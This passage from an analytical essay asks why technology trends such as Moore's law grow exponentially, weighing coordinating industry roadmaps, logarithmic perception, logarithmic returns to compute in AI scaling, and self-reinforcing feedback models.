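The central assumption of the 1994 revision was that complexity would keep quadrupling every three years for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but the participants could not agree on how progress would slow, so they planned for no slowdown. An exponential is easier to agree on because people who disagree about the future can still extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

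The American roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS, when organisations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1997. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*, the first international edition came out in 1998, and full revisions followed in odd-numbered years until 2013.

### Why separate companies need a shared date

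Moore recalled a 1964 panel discussion that shows what can happen when people forecast the parts of an industry separately. An executive from Texas Instruments predicted that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year. One from Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a wafer, and one from Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together, these forecasts meant the whole industry would need 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. The wafer forecasts turned out roughly right, but the demand forecast was so low that a factory built to match it would have been much too small.

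In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains why chip companies need to coordinate. Making a chip takes many steps, and different companies supply the tools and materials for each. A change to one step usually requires changes to the steps before and after it, so companies have to start work long before the generation of chips that will need it. They can't fully see one another's plans, but with a shared target, each supplier knows what to aim for.

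A company developing a light-sensitive coating for the next node does best to finish when everyone else is ready, and so does every other company. If it finishes two years before the lithography machines are ready, it has spent the money and has nobody to sell to, while if it is two years late, chip makers will have chosen another coating. Mody cites the historian David Brock, who compared Moore's law to a law passed by Congress. Leading companies and institutions in effect legislated it because it helped them coordinate. Mody writes that even chief executives felt bound by it because they believed their competitors and partners were.

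This is a convincing reason for the industry to keep to *a* schedule. It doesn't explain why the schedule was two or three years per node, since a supplier could coordinate just as well around a four-year schedule.

Intel also had its own reasons to promote a schedule. The history *Driving Semiconductor Innovation: Moore's Law at Fairchild and Intel* (2020) describes the law as a tool Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could stay on the curve only if other companies developed the materials and equipment, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry and established the roadmaps. By this account, they deliberately made the prediction self-fulfilling. Mollick (2006) likewise describes how predictions based on the law became production goals.

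### Progress as a control system

A control system compares a result with a target and adjusts the effort to close the gap, as a thermostat does with heating. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Does Reality Drive Straight Lines On Graphs*, applied this idea to Moore's law to explain why major inventions leave no visible mark on the chart. For example, lithography with deep-ultraviolet lasers arrived around 1980 and helped transistors keep shrinking, but the line doesn't bend upward there. The invention could still have mattered. If the lack of a bend proved otherwise, the same reasoning would rule out every other invention too, leaving nothing to cause the progress.

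Alexander argues that physics allowed transistors to shrink at this pace, and people such as Intel's leaders committed to achieving it. They could relax a little in other areas after a big advance in one, and they put more resources into any problem that stalled progress until it was solved. If nobody had invented laser lithography, they would have spent more on some other way of reaching the same density. The invention therefore mattered only to the extent that it was better than the alternative, and its benefit was effort saved elsewhere.

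A simple model shows what such a system would do to a trend. Let $d_t$ be the gap between the target and the actual level in year $t$, measured in logarithms so that 0.1 is roughly 10%. Then

$$d_t = (1-k)\,d_{t-1} + \delta + n_t$$

where $k$ is the share of last year's gap that extra effort closes, $\delta$ is the amount by which growth would fall short of the target rate without extra effort, and $n_t$ is a random shock.

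With $k = 0$ and $\delta = 0$, nobody corrects deviations from the line, and the series is the random walk from the earlier example. After 25 years of 10% shocks, it is typically off its line by a factor of about 1.6. If companies close 30% of the gap each year, 17% of a shock remains after five years, and the series typically stays within about 14% of the line however long it runs.

In the model, growth can also stay constant when the work gets harder. Suppose progress would now fall 6% a year short of the target without extra effort, so $\delta = 0.06$. The gap widens until it reaches $\delta/k$, or 0.2, which is about 18% below the line. At that point the extra effort makes up the shortfall, and growth returns to the target rate. If the work keeps getting harder, though, $\delta$ keeps rising and companies have to keep adding effort.

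All this assumes that the target line stays fixed. If planners draw a new line from wherever the industry is now, they don't try to make up for past shocks, and the series is a random walk again even though everyone is aiming at a target. ITRS planners revised their roadmap every two years, so they may have done some of both. Farmer and Lafond's finding that technology costs behave more like a random walk is therefore evidence against a fixed line, but not against targets in general.

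Alexander saw that anyone could use his argument to excuse a policy that had no visible effect, by claiming that a control system hid the effect. His first example, a chart of US air pollution falling at the same pace before and after the Clean Air Act, also has a simpler explanation. A reader pointed out that the chart marked the 1990 amendments, which did not change the standards regulators had already set for the four pollutants shown.

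Another reader suggested looking for what stopped happening when an invention arrived. If chip companies aim for the line, the variation missing from transistor counts should appear in their budgets and staff. Moore said in 1997 that the industry used to do this work "relatively casually" but now needed teams of PhDs to make an equivalent advance. That fits the theory, but it is one executive's impression and doesn't show whether spending fell after a lucky breakthrough.

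There is better evidence that shortfalls attracted effort. The 1992 roadmap concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging compared with factory technology, so SEMATECH's board started programmes in those areas in 1993. Intel is a larger example. It left the memory business in 1985, and Flamm calculates that by 1991 it was adopting new nodes three years after the memory makers. It then began introducing a node every two years while the others still took three. It was one year behind by 1995 and had caught up by 1997.

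The other half of the argument, that companies relax when they are ahead, has much less support. Moore wrote that once the industry recognised it was producing a new node every three years, companies moved to every two years to get ahead of the competition. Density growth rose from 26% a year, which is a doubling every three years, to 41% a year. This kind of competition can keep growth from falling, but it doesn't hold growth at a fixed rate, because companies may not slow down when they get ahead of the trend.

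### Could a rival simply go faster?

In 2011, a commenter suggested that Intel worked to maintain Moore's law, and orthonormal asked why the company would care. Intel would lose money if it spent more on progress than the progress was worth, and it would leave "a vast gap" for a competitor if it deliberately held back its research. On this view, each company advances as fast as is profitable, and the target has no effect.

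A chip maker gains little by being ready for a new node before its suppliers are, because it can't print smaller features without machines, coatings and materials that mostly come from other companies. Intel's catch-up fits this explanation. It could introduce nodes faster than the memory makers because it was following them, so much of the equipment it needed presumably existed already. A company at the front would have needed its suppliers to speed up too.

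But suppliers and chip makers could also agree to go faster, and in 1991 they tried. Nearly 100 representatives of industry, universities and government met in North Carolina to consider a plan called MicroTech 2000, which aimed for a 0.12 µm process by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. According to Spencer and Seidel, the industry generally thought it could speed up the technology but questioned whether doing so was worth the cost. The 1992 roadmap put 0.12 µm in 2004.

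By Flamm's account, the industry was making chips at 0.13 µm around 2002, about two years later than the ambitious plan and two years earlier than the official one (the comparison is approximate because 0.13 and 0.12 µm are not quite the same). VipulNaik had argued that an industry able to dictate its progress by roadmap could have written a faster one. The chip industry did write a faster one and missed it, which supports his view that roadmaps can't set the pace at will. However, companies didn't keep to the official plan's slower pace either.

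Flamm gives the roadmaps more credit, attributing the move from three-year to two-year nodes to explicit coordination, which its American sponsors had wanted as a way to speed up. This is plausible, but Intel was already racing to catch up then, and competition could have produced the same result. Even the date of the change is uncertain. Early roadmaps put it in 1995, and editions after 2004 moved it to 1998.

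When companies coordinated and competed harder in the 1990s, they sped up and kept the faster pace for more than a decade. The technology may have become easier to improve, but if it hadn't, the old three-year pace was slower than it had to be. This casts some doubt on a common argument, made by the computer scientist Calvin Lin in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Keeps Going, Defying Expectations*, that if the industry could have gone faster, someone would have done it. In the same article, Peter Denning allows that Moore's law may be self-fulfilling but finds it mysterious that the rate should be constant, and at this particular value.

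### When a target distorts the work

Aiming for a number can also lead a company to build a worse product. In reply to orthonormal, the commenter David Gerard gave the example of Intel's Pentium 4 processor, introduced in 2000. He wrote that Intel designed it for the highest possible clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, because a high number looked good in marketing. Actual performance suffered. Intel's main competitor, AMD, sold processors that did more work per cycle, per watt and per dollar, and Intel recovered only by basing its next processors on the older Pentium III design.

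This is a forum comment, and engineers might give other reasons for the design. If this account is right, a leading company organised its work around a headline number for years, though orthonormal's point about competition still holds because AMD took advantage of the mistake. The trend in clock speed still ended in 2004, so making it a target was not enough to sustain it.

Node targets had a milder problem. Each node should have halved the area of a transistor, but figures that Intel gave its shareholders in 2015 imply a reduction of only 38% per node from 130 to 22 nanometres, which raises density by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2. A company could thus introduce each node on schedule and still fall behind the original Moore's law. Flamm says the main reason was increasingly complex wiring. He also finds it puzzling that the reduction was exactly 38% every time, and suspects that Intel reported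 a long-run trend instead of measuring each generation. If so, the data look smooth partly because Intel assumed a steady trend.

### What happened when the schedule slipped

From 2007, Intel advertised its two-year schedule as "tick-tock". It moved an existing processor design to a new node one year and introduced a better design on that node the next. The two-year cycle ended with the 14-nanometre node in 2014. In July 2015 chief executive Brian Krzanich said the pace was now closer to two and a half years (Fortune, 2015). Intel then postponed its 10-nanometre chips from 2016 to late 2017, according to MIT Technology Review, and by November 2017 Flamm expected them no earlier than late 2018, about four years after the 14-nanometre node. If each node doubles density, lengthening the interval from two years to four cuts density growth from 41% a year to 19%.

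The shared roadmap, the ITRS, was ending too. Seven broader teams had already replaced its 17 working groups in 2015, according to Semiconductor Digest. MIT Technology Review reported that the final ITRS expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2021, because making them smaller would no longer be economical. The ITRS still insisted that Moore's law would continue for some time, according to HPCwire. In May 2016 the engineering organisation IEEE announced a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which was to cover whole computing systems and their software as well as chips.

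Intel's schedule had slipped before the last ITRS came out, which suggests that progress did not slow because the industry removed the target. Flamm reports that Intel and other companies withdrew from the ITRS around 2012, which would mean the roadmap weakened before the schedule slipped. But his date may not be reliable, because he also says the last official edition appeared in 2012, and later ones did appear.

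More likely, the work became too expensive for the old schedule. Larger wafers had repeatedly offset the rising cost of processing silicon, and in 2005 the industry expected the next size, 450 mm, to arrive with the 22-nanometre node. Intel adopted that node in 2012 without the larger wafers, and they had still not arrived by 2017, even though Intel had good reason to want them and equipment makers knew the target date. In Alexander's terms, the shortfall had become too large for the control system to correct.

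In 2021, the average microprocessor's transistor count was still close to the trend of doubling every two years that began in 1971, even though Intel had been introducing new nodes half as often. Competitors such as TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for others, kept introducing new nodes, although many people in the industry considered TSMC's 10-nanometre node only half a step beyond Intel's previous one. At least from 2014 to 2021, the trend did not depend on one company's schedule or one committee's roadmap. If targets kept it going in those years, they were the targets of several competing companies and their customers.

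### Does AI have targets like these?

AI companies announce targets, but few specify a rate of growth. Targets for semiconductor nodes included both a multiple and a date (twice the density every two or three years), which together define an exponential. AI targets usually include a multiple or a date, but not both.

The nearest equivalent is the release schedule for AI chips. In June 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would introduce a new generation of data-centre chips every year, instead of about every two. AMD announced a yearly schedule for its own AI chips the same month. Knowing the schedule helps the companies that supply memory, cooling equipment and buildings, for the reasons Mody gives. But neither company promised a fixed improvement per generation, so a new chip could be on schedule whether it improved performance by 20% or doubled it.

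Chip price-performance doesn't look tightly controlled either, because it grew so unevenly between 2023 and 2025 in Epoch AI's figures. Nvidia may aim for a steady average across generations, but that is an inference from the average itself.

Plans for data centres set a total amount rather than a growth rate. When OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project in January 2025, they said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years. Many growth paths would meet that total, including a flat $125 billion a year. The plan does commit builders and power companies to a very large increase in capacity, which can keep training compute growing for a while.

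Laboratories sometimes describe a new model by how much more compute they used than for the last one. In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, wrote that each increase of 0.5 in a GPT model's version number meant roughly ten times as much compute for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. An increase of 1 would then mean roughly a hundred times as much. That matches the observed growth of about fivefold a year only if these full steps come every 2.9 years, and the numbering doesn't fix the interval. Karpathy was also describing models that OpenAI had already built, so his remark wasn't a commitment about future ones.

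No major laboratory appears to have published a commitment to multiply its training compute by a fixed factor every year. A laboratory might have such a target internally, or it might buy as much compute as it can afford because it expects its rivals to do the same. Either policy could produce fivefold annual growth for several years. Budgets and chip orders from before each training run could help distinguish them, because only a laboratory with a fixed target would plan for the same growth when chips were scarce or money was short.

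## Logarithmic perception: equal steps that are equal percentages

A shared target can keep an industry on a trend, but it doesn't explain why the trend is exponential. Chip makers planned to double density with each node, but they could have planned to add the same number of transistors each time. One proposed reason is psychological. In the 2011 discussion that orthonormal started, a commenter named Manfred wrote that "the human sense of scale or progress is vaguely exponential". People may work to make some trends exponential because exponential growth feels like steady progress.

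Manfred offered this only as a possibility and gave no evidence. Another commenter, AlanCrowe, reached a similar result without appealing to perception. He thought cautious engineers avoid doing too much at once, so they make trains more powerful, bridges longer and mines deeper by 20% or 50% over the previous record. He conceded that this doesn't predict a steady rate of growth. It roughly fixes the size of each step, but not the time between steps.

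Lienhard (1979), a mechanical engineer, developed a quantitative version of this idea in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*. He assumed that people come to associate a certain percentage improvement with each kind of device, and that they will "neither demand nor absorb" more than that in one generation. He took a generation to be 30 years, roughly an engineer's productive working life.

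### Why equal sensations would mean equal ratios

In 1834 the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber reported that people's ability to tell two stimuli apart depends on the ratio between them. If $S$ is the strength of a stimulus and $\Delta S$ is the smallest change a person can detect, then

$$\Delta S = wS$$

where $w$ is a constant fraction. Someone who can just detect 2 grams added to 100 grams would need 20 grams added to a kilogram.

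Weber's former student Gustav Fechner added an assumption, that every barely noticeable step feels the same size. Counting such steps upward from the weakest detectable stimulus, $S_0$, gives a logarithmic formula for the strength of the sensation:

$$\psi = m \ln(S/S_0)$$

Each doubling of the stimulus then adds the same amount of sensation.

Many psychologists call this combination the Weber–Fechner law. Algom objects in *The Weber–Fechner Law* that this merges two independent laws. Weber's law covers only which differences people can detect, not how strong anything feels. An explanation of technological trends needs the second part, because it depends on how large an improvement feels. A customer may detect a 5% gain in speed but find it less impressive than the last 5% gain.

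Suppose, then, that customers perceive the gain from an old product to a new one as $k \ln(\text{new}/\text{old})$, and that every product generation has to feel better than the last by the same amount $s$. If $Q_i$ is the performance of generation $i$,

$$k \ln\frac{Q_{i+1}}{Q_i} = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{Q_{i+1}}{Q_i} = e^{s/k}$$

The right-hand side is a constant $r$, so performance after $i$ generations is $Q_0 r^i$, which is exponential in the number of generations. It is exponential in time only if the generations also come at equal intervals. If they are $T$ years apart, performance grows at a rate of $s/(kT)$ a year.

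Perception might fix $s$ and $k$, but it doesn't determine the interval $T$. If engineers need one year for the first generation, two for the second, three for the third, and so on, ten generations take 55 years. Growth slows with each generation, even though customers perceive equal steps. Something else must therefore set the interval, such as the shared schedules in the chip industry's roadmaps.

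A company might also launch a product whenever its technology had improved enough to impress people. Its products would then improve in equal ratios whether the technology was growing exponentially, linearly or in bursts, and only the launch dates would differ. Equal percentage steps between products are therefore weak evidence that perception drives the technology.

### Lienhard's fourteen technologies

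In Lienhard's version, the 30-year generation supplies the interval. If a device's quality $Q$ increases by a factor of $n$ in each generation, then

$$Q = Q_0\, n^{(t-t_0)/30}$$

He fitted this formula to records of 14 technologies, including these seven (the yearly rates follow from $n$):

| Technology | Measure | Period | $n$ | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 | 2.1% |
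| Mechanical clocks | Days until one second of error | 1400–1920 | 1.96 | 2.3% |
| Steam power plants | Thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| Air transport | Speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1 | 8.0% |
| Low temperatures | Inverse of absolute temperature | 1860–1936 | 21.5 | 11% |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets | Maximum height | 1926–1957 | 807 | 25% |
| Integrated circuits | Components per circuit | 1959–1976 | 2 billion | 104% |

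The fits look good, with a correlation of 0.97 between Lienhard's line and the data for both steam engines and clocks. Thomas Newcomen's early steam engines converted about 0.6% of the heat in their fuel into work, and an engine of 1843 converted 14%. Lienhard's line for steam engines starts close to 0.6% and reaches about 12.5% by 1843.

A correlation that high can still hide a long pause when the quantity grows so much. One clock from 1758 on Lienhard's list ran for 9.8 days before it was off by a second, while the Greenwich Observatory's clock from 1850 ran for 6.7 days. The fitted line rises from about 3 days to 25 over those 92 years, so the earlier clock was about three times better than the line and the later one nearly four times worse. On these figures, clockmakers went three generations without the expected doublings before observatory clocks caught up later in the century.

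Lienhard's best evidence for separate expectations is land transport. Aircraft overtook ground vehicles after the First World War, and their top speed increased tenfold per generation, but ground speed records kept rising at their old pace. He took this to mean that people still had separate reasons for wanting faster ground vehicles. He may be right, but ground vehicles also pose different engineering problems from aircraft.

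Across all 14 technologies, $n$ ranges from less than 2 for land transport and clocks to a trillion for computers. Under Fechner's law any constant ratio feels like steady progress, so the law doesn't explain why people would be satisfied with clocks that become twice as accurate in a generation but expect rockets to climb 807 times higher. Lienhard suggested that $n$ depends on the expectations of the society in which a device first appears. But he had no separate measure of those expectations, so he could only infer them from the growth rates they were supposed to explain.

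For the fastest technologies, people also had little time to form expectations. The integrated-circuit record covers 17 years, just over half a generation, and the computer record covers 25. Part of the variation in $n$ comes from the choice of measure. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so land transport would have an $n$ of about 3.5 if Lienhard had measured energy instead of speed. Basnet and Magee's account of why rates differ is more useful, because an engineer can examine how a device's parts interact and how its performance scales without looking at its growth curve.

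Lienhard also found a break in the 1830s. For technologies that began earlier, quality took around 40 years to increase by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). For those that began later, this time itself fell by a factor of $e$ every 36 years. He concluded that technology had begun to drive its own improvement, because the faster engineers saw other things improving, the more improvement they demanded from the next invention. He found that the rate for an established technology never changed, so the acceleration came only from new inventions.

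Neither finding has held up well. Lienhard calculated that if the trend continued, devices invented in 1979 would improve by a factor of $e$ every eight months, or about 4.5-fold a year. The fastest technology Basnet and Magee measured improves by 65% a year, though many of their technologies are older. The finding that established rates never change doesn't fit integrated circuits well. Lienhard's figure for them amounts to a doubling every year, but in 1975 Moore had already cut his forecast to a doubling every two years. At the slower pace, $n$ is about 33,000 instead of 2 billion.

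Wanting a percentage gain also doesn't make it feasible. Steam plants fell below Lienhard's line after about 1850 as they approached the limits of their materials and of thermodynamics, although anyone buying coal still had reason to want more efficient ones. He called such technologies "complete" and left their later years out of his fits. That is reasonable for describing progress while it lasts, but it means he studied only periods in which the next step was possible. His premise limits how much improvement people will accept, but it doesn't explain why engineers should be able to reach that limit generation after generation.

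### Does the psychology apply to computers?

Fechner's law is about sensations such as brightness and loudness, and people don't sense the number of transistors in a chip. Customers notice how long a program takes to open or how much a computer costs, which depend on many things besides the number of transistors. Engineers follow transistor counts and benchmark scores, but they read them as numbers. Algom argues that Weber's law doesn't apply to written numbers, because any young child can tell 3 from 4 without error, and an adult can tell 200 from 201. He criticises a study that reported a threshold of 8% for written numbers, which would mean that the next number up that people can tell from 200 is 216.

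The cause of Weber's law may not apply to hardware either, because a processor's transistor count doesn't fluctuate as physical stimuli do. Stronger stimuli usually fluctuate more, and Algom thinks the law may arise because the sense organs register these fluctuations, so that a small change is harder to detect in a strong stimulus.

Manfred's idea need not depend on the senses. In 1738, almost a century before Weber's experiments, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the value a person places on a small gain in wealth is inversely proportional to the wealth they already have. If $u$ is the value of wealth $x$, then $du = b\,dx/x$, where $b$ is a constant, and adding up the small gains gives a logarithm. An engineer might judge a new chip against their current one in the same way. This seems a better foundation for Manfred's idea than Weber's experiments, but someone would still have to show that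 people value computing power as Bernoulli thought they valued money.

Fechner's formula also has a rival. The twentieth-century psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to put numbers on how strong various stimuli felt, and found that their answers followed a power law:

$$\psi = M S^b$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and the first product generation doubles performance. If every later generation has to add the same amount of sensation as the first, the square root of performance rises by the same amount each time. After ten generations, performance has increased 26-fold, compared with 1,024-fold under Fechner's formula. The percentage gain shrinks with each generation, so growth is no longer exponential.

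However, customers might want each generation to feel better by the same *percentage*, not by the same amount. Under Stevens's law, performance must then improve by a constant ratio each generation, which is again exponential growth. So the result depends on what "equally better" means, which Manfred didn't specify. Stevens's evidence doesn't settle the matter, because he assumed that the numbers people gave directly measured their sensations, and Algom points out that he never justified this.

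There is therefore very little direct evidence for the perception account. Lienhard measured machines rather than expectations, and laboratory work on brightness or loudness shows little about how engineers plan a product. A proper test would involve asking engineers or customers how large successive improvements had seemed to them, and then checking whether companies chose the size of the next step to keep that impression constant. It would be even stronger evidence if records showed that a company had held back a larger improvement because it thought customers wouldn't appreciate it.

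### When the benefits themselves are logarithmic

People may have a better reason to judge progress by ratios, since each doubling of a technology may actually bring only the same fixed benefit. Elektor's *How can a society survive twenty-five years of exponential technology growth?*, a magazine article from September 1997, combines this idea with logarithmic perception. Transport took centuries to become about a thousand times faster, from a horse cart that covers 30 kilometres in a day to a supersonic aircraft that covers them in a minute. Information technology has made gains of that size in 10 to 15 years. The article argues that people cope so easily because "usefulness is a logarithmic function of technology", so exponential growth produces only linear progress in usefulness.

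This rule is now called Claasen's law, after Theo Claasen, who was chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors. Under the law, going from 128 to 256 megabytes of memory helps as much as going from 256 to 512. In *High speed*, Claasen (1999) questioned whether a processor's clock speed, by then important in marketing, really gave silicon its computing power, and asked what the average consumer would gain from endless increases.

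The *Elektor* article treats perceived progress and usefulness as the same thing, but they can differ. The error in a weather forecast, for example, can be measured in degrees and doesn't depend on anyone's perception. If doubling the computing power always reduces the error by the same fraction of a degree, the returns are logarithmic even if nobody notices the improvement.

Claasen's law is only a rule of thumb, but Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on this kind of relationship in five fields:

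| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power | Growth in computing power per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 rating points | 88% | 38% |
| Go programs | 246 rating points | 49% | 95% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 70% |

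Chess shows why returns might be logarithmic. A program looks ahead through possible moves, and the number of positions multiplies at each step. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead produces 10,000 positions and looking six ahead produces a million. With $b$ options at each step, looking $d$ steps ahead requires $N = b^d$ evaluations, so

$$d = \frac{\ln N}{\ln b}$$

If every extra step of foresight improves play by the same amount, strength rises with the logarithm of computing power. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* extends this argument to many kinds of search, including planning. Good rules of thumb let a program ignore most of the options, which makes $b$ smaller, so each further step takes less computation but still multiplies the total.

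Research may have logarithmic returns for a different reason. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) predicts them wherever a field consists of many dissimilar problems, as in research, lobbying and industrial innovation. For example, if as many problems take between 10 and 100 hours to solve as take between 100 and 1,000, each tenfold increase in effort solves about the same number of new ones.

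The figures from Thompson and colleagues are uncertain. The protein-folding result is based on only five models. At BP, computing power rose almost steadily from year to year, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of time. They estimate that more computing raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points a year, while the exhaustion of easy sites lowered it by 14. Because these effects are large and opposite, an error in estimating one would change the estimate of the other.

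Chess programs got better at using computing power over the same decades that they got more of it, so the correlation probably reflects some of the programmers' work as well as the added computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors to beat him. The 12% that their analysis attributes to everything except computing power therefore looks too small. They also rely on experiments such as weather forecasters letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether the forecast improves. These experiments show that computing power helps, but not what share of past progress it caused.

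The returns may not be exactly logarithmic. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, and these described the data about as well. Returns still diminish steeply under these power laws. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computing power improves the result by 12%, and doubling the result takes about a million times the computing power.

How much a program appears to gain from more computing power depends partly on the scale used to measure its performance. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, with a 400-point difference corresponding to odds of ten to one. A gain of 242 points from ten times the computing power therefore quadruples a program's odds against a given opponent, which is a much larger improvement than it might seem from the points alone.

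### Why an AI developer would multiply compute

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas for how an AI model improves as developers increase its size, its data or its training compute. They usually measure a model's loss, which for a language model reflects how badly it predicts the next piece of text. For training compute $C$, the basic form is

$$L = aC^{-\alpha}$$

OpenAI's 2020 estimate of the exponent $\alpha$ was about 0.05, which means that halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that such laws describe very poor returns, even though they inspired enormous investment. He makes the same point about OpenAI's chart for its o1 model. Accuracy on difficult school mathematics problems rises in a nearly straight line, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy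 requires multiplying compute by roughly the same factor.

Adding a small amount of compute therefore barely lowers the loss. GPT-3 used roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about 70 times as many as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as many as GPT-3. At an exponent of 0.05, each of those jumps would lower the loss by 19%. If OpenAI had added the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4's compute, the total would have grown by 1.5% and the loss would have fallen by less than 0.1%. A developer who wants the next model to be visibly better has to multiply its compute, regardless of how customers perceive improvements.

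The yearly growth rate also depends on the time between releases. GPT-3 appeared a little over a year after GPT-2, and GPT-4 almost three years after GPT-3, so the same 70-fold step meant growth of more than 20-fold a year the first time and between four- and fivefold a year the second.

A power law also requires the same multiple of compute at each step only if developers want the same *percentage* reduction in loss each time. Cutting the loss by 10% always takes about eight times the compute, but cutting it by equal amounts takes larger and larger multiples: about 38 times to go from 6 to 5, 87 times from 5 to 4, and 315 times from 4 to 3. If developers wanted equal reductions at equal intervals, training compute would have to grow faster than exponentially.

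Developers can get part of each multiple from better methods instead of more hardware. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) treats the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", an abstract measure of the work done on a model, separate from how efficiently physical hardware does that work. On this view, diminishing returns mean that continued scaling needs repeated doublings of efficiency. Ord accepts that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year, but points out that they don't change the exponent, so the next equal improvement still takes the same multiple of compute.

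Some improvements don't follow this pattern. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o in mathematics and science to a new kind of training in multi-step reasoning, rather than to much more training compute. Straight lines on benchmark charts also can't continue forever, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. Ord shows in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that these lines become S-curves over a wide enough range. The logarithmic pattern describes the middle of the curve, where most of the gains happen.

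### Why anyone pays for logarithmic gains

Diminishing returns are normally a reason to stop buying. Suppose a developer gains a benefit worth $a \ln C$ dollars from compute $C$, at a price of $p$ dollars per operation. The net benefit, $a \ln C - pC$, is greatest when

$$C = \frac{a}{p}$$

The developer's total spending, $pC$, then equals $a$, whatever the price. If the price of computing halves, the developer buys twice as much and spends the same amount. Logarithmic returns would therefore make compute use grow exactly as fast as price-performance, and any exponential growth would come from the hardware trend. Since the cost of training runs has risen about 3.5-fold a year, either the value of each step must have risen too, or developers have been spending for some other reason.

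Spending on hardware can fall when the next step in performance becomes less valuable, as it did in computer chess. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware behind leading chess programs peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, then declined. Gaining another 242 rating points would have required about ten times the computing power after those matches, just as before them, but the most valuable prize, beating Kasparov, had already been won.

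Ord thinks the largest rewards from AI may still lie ahead. Systems that could replace much of human labour would be worth so much that even very inefficient scaling might be worthwhile. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, a participant considers the assumption that a model that can do tasks twice as long is worth twice as much, because a person would charge twice the wages. Doubling the task length would then justify at most a doubling of cost, but the participant finds the assumption implausible and asks whether anyone has evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that value jumps at certain thresholds. A $100,000 query could be worth far more than a thousand $100 queries if it solved an open research problem that none of the cheaper ones could.

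## Learning and feedback: progress that feeds further progress

Each advance in computing may help produce the next one. Kurzweil wrote in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that people designed the first computers on paper and built them by hand, whereas later designers used computers to work out many details of the next generation. If better computers speed up improvements to computers, the gains should get larger over time, as they do on an exponential curve.

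Kurzweil, whose dispute with Tuomi concerned how exponential the record is, calls this the law of accelerating returns. He gave the equations in The Singularity Is Near's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book. Let $V$ be the calculations per second that a given sum buys, and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

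$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives $dW/dt = c_1 c_2 W$, so both quantities grow exponentially at the rate $c_1 c_2$. If its assumptions hold, the model explains why growth is exponential, but it doesn't explain the sizes of the two constants that set the rate.

Kurzweil also wrote that the economy "snaps back" to its old path after a recession. Pavitra objects that if growth feeds on itself, the losses from a recession should be permanent. This objection only partly applies to Kurzweil's model, in which knowledge feeds its own growth. Engineers don't forget how to build computers when a recession closes factories. But a recession could still slow the growth of knowledge while it lasted, and that loss would be permanent.

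### How exact the feedback has to be

The exponential result is fragile. Suppose that the feedback is a little weaker or stronger than proportional:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx^p$$

The growth rate is then $kx^{p-1}$, which stays constant only if $p$ is exactly 1. If $p$ is lower, growth slows as $x$ rises, and if $p$ is higher, growth speeds up until $x$ becomes infinite at a finite date. Here is what happens to a quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it every two years:

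| $p$ | Level after 20 years | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 8.9 years |
| 0.9 | 194 | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 1,024 | 2 years |
| 1.1 | 135,000 | 7 months |
| 1.5 | infinite before year 6 | – |

Transistor counts rose about 25-million-fold between 1971 and 2021. If feedback alone drove this growth, and the growth rate at the end was within a factor of two of the rate at the start, the exponent $p$ must have been between 0.96 and 1.04. Kurzweil's argument for proportional feedback is too loose to explain why $p$ would be that close to 1. The same exponent matters in forecasts about AI speeding up AI research.

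The roboticist Hans Moravec ran into this problem when he tried several versions of the model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He first assumed that each addition to knowledge, $W$, *multiplies* computer speed, $V$, so that $V = e^W$. For example, one discovery might halve the work a program needs, and another might double the number of circuits in a given space. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a constant pace, $W$ rises linearly and $V$ rises exponentially, which produces Moore's law without any feedback.

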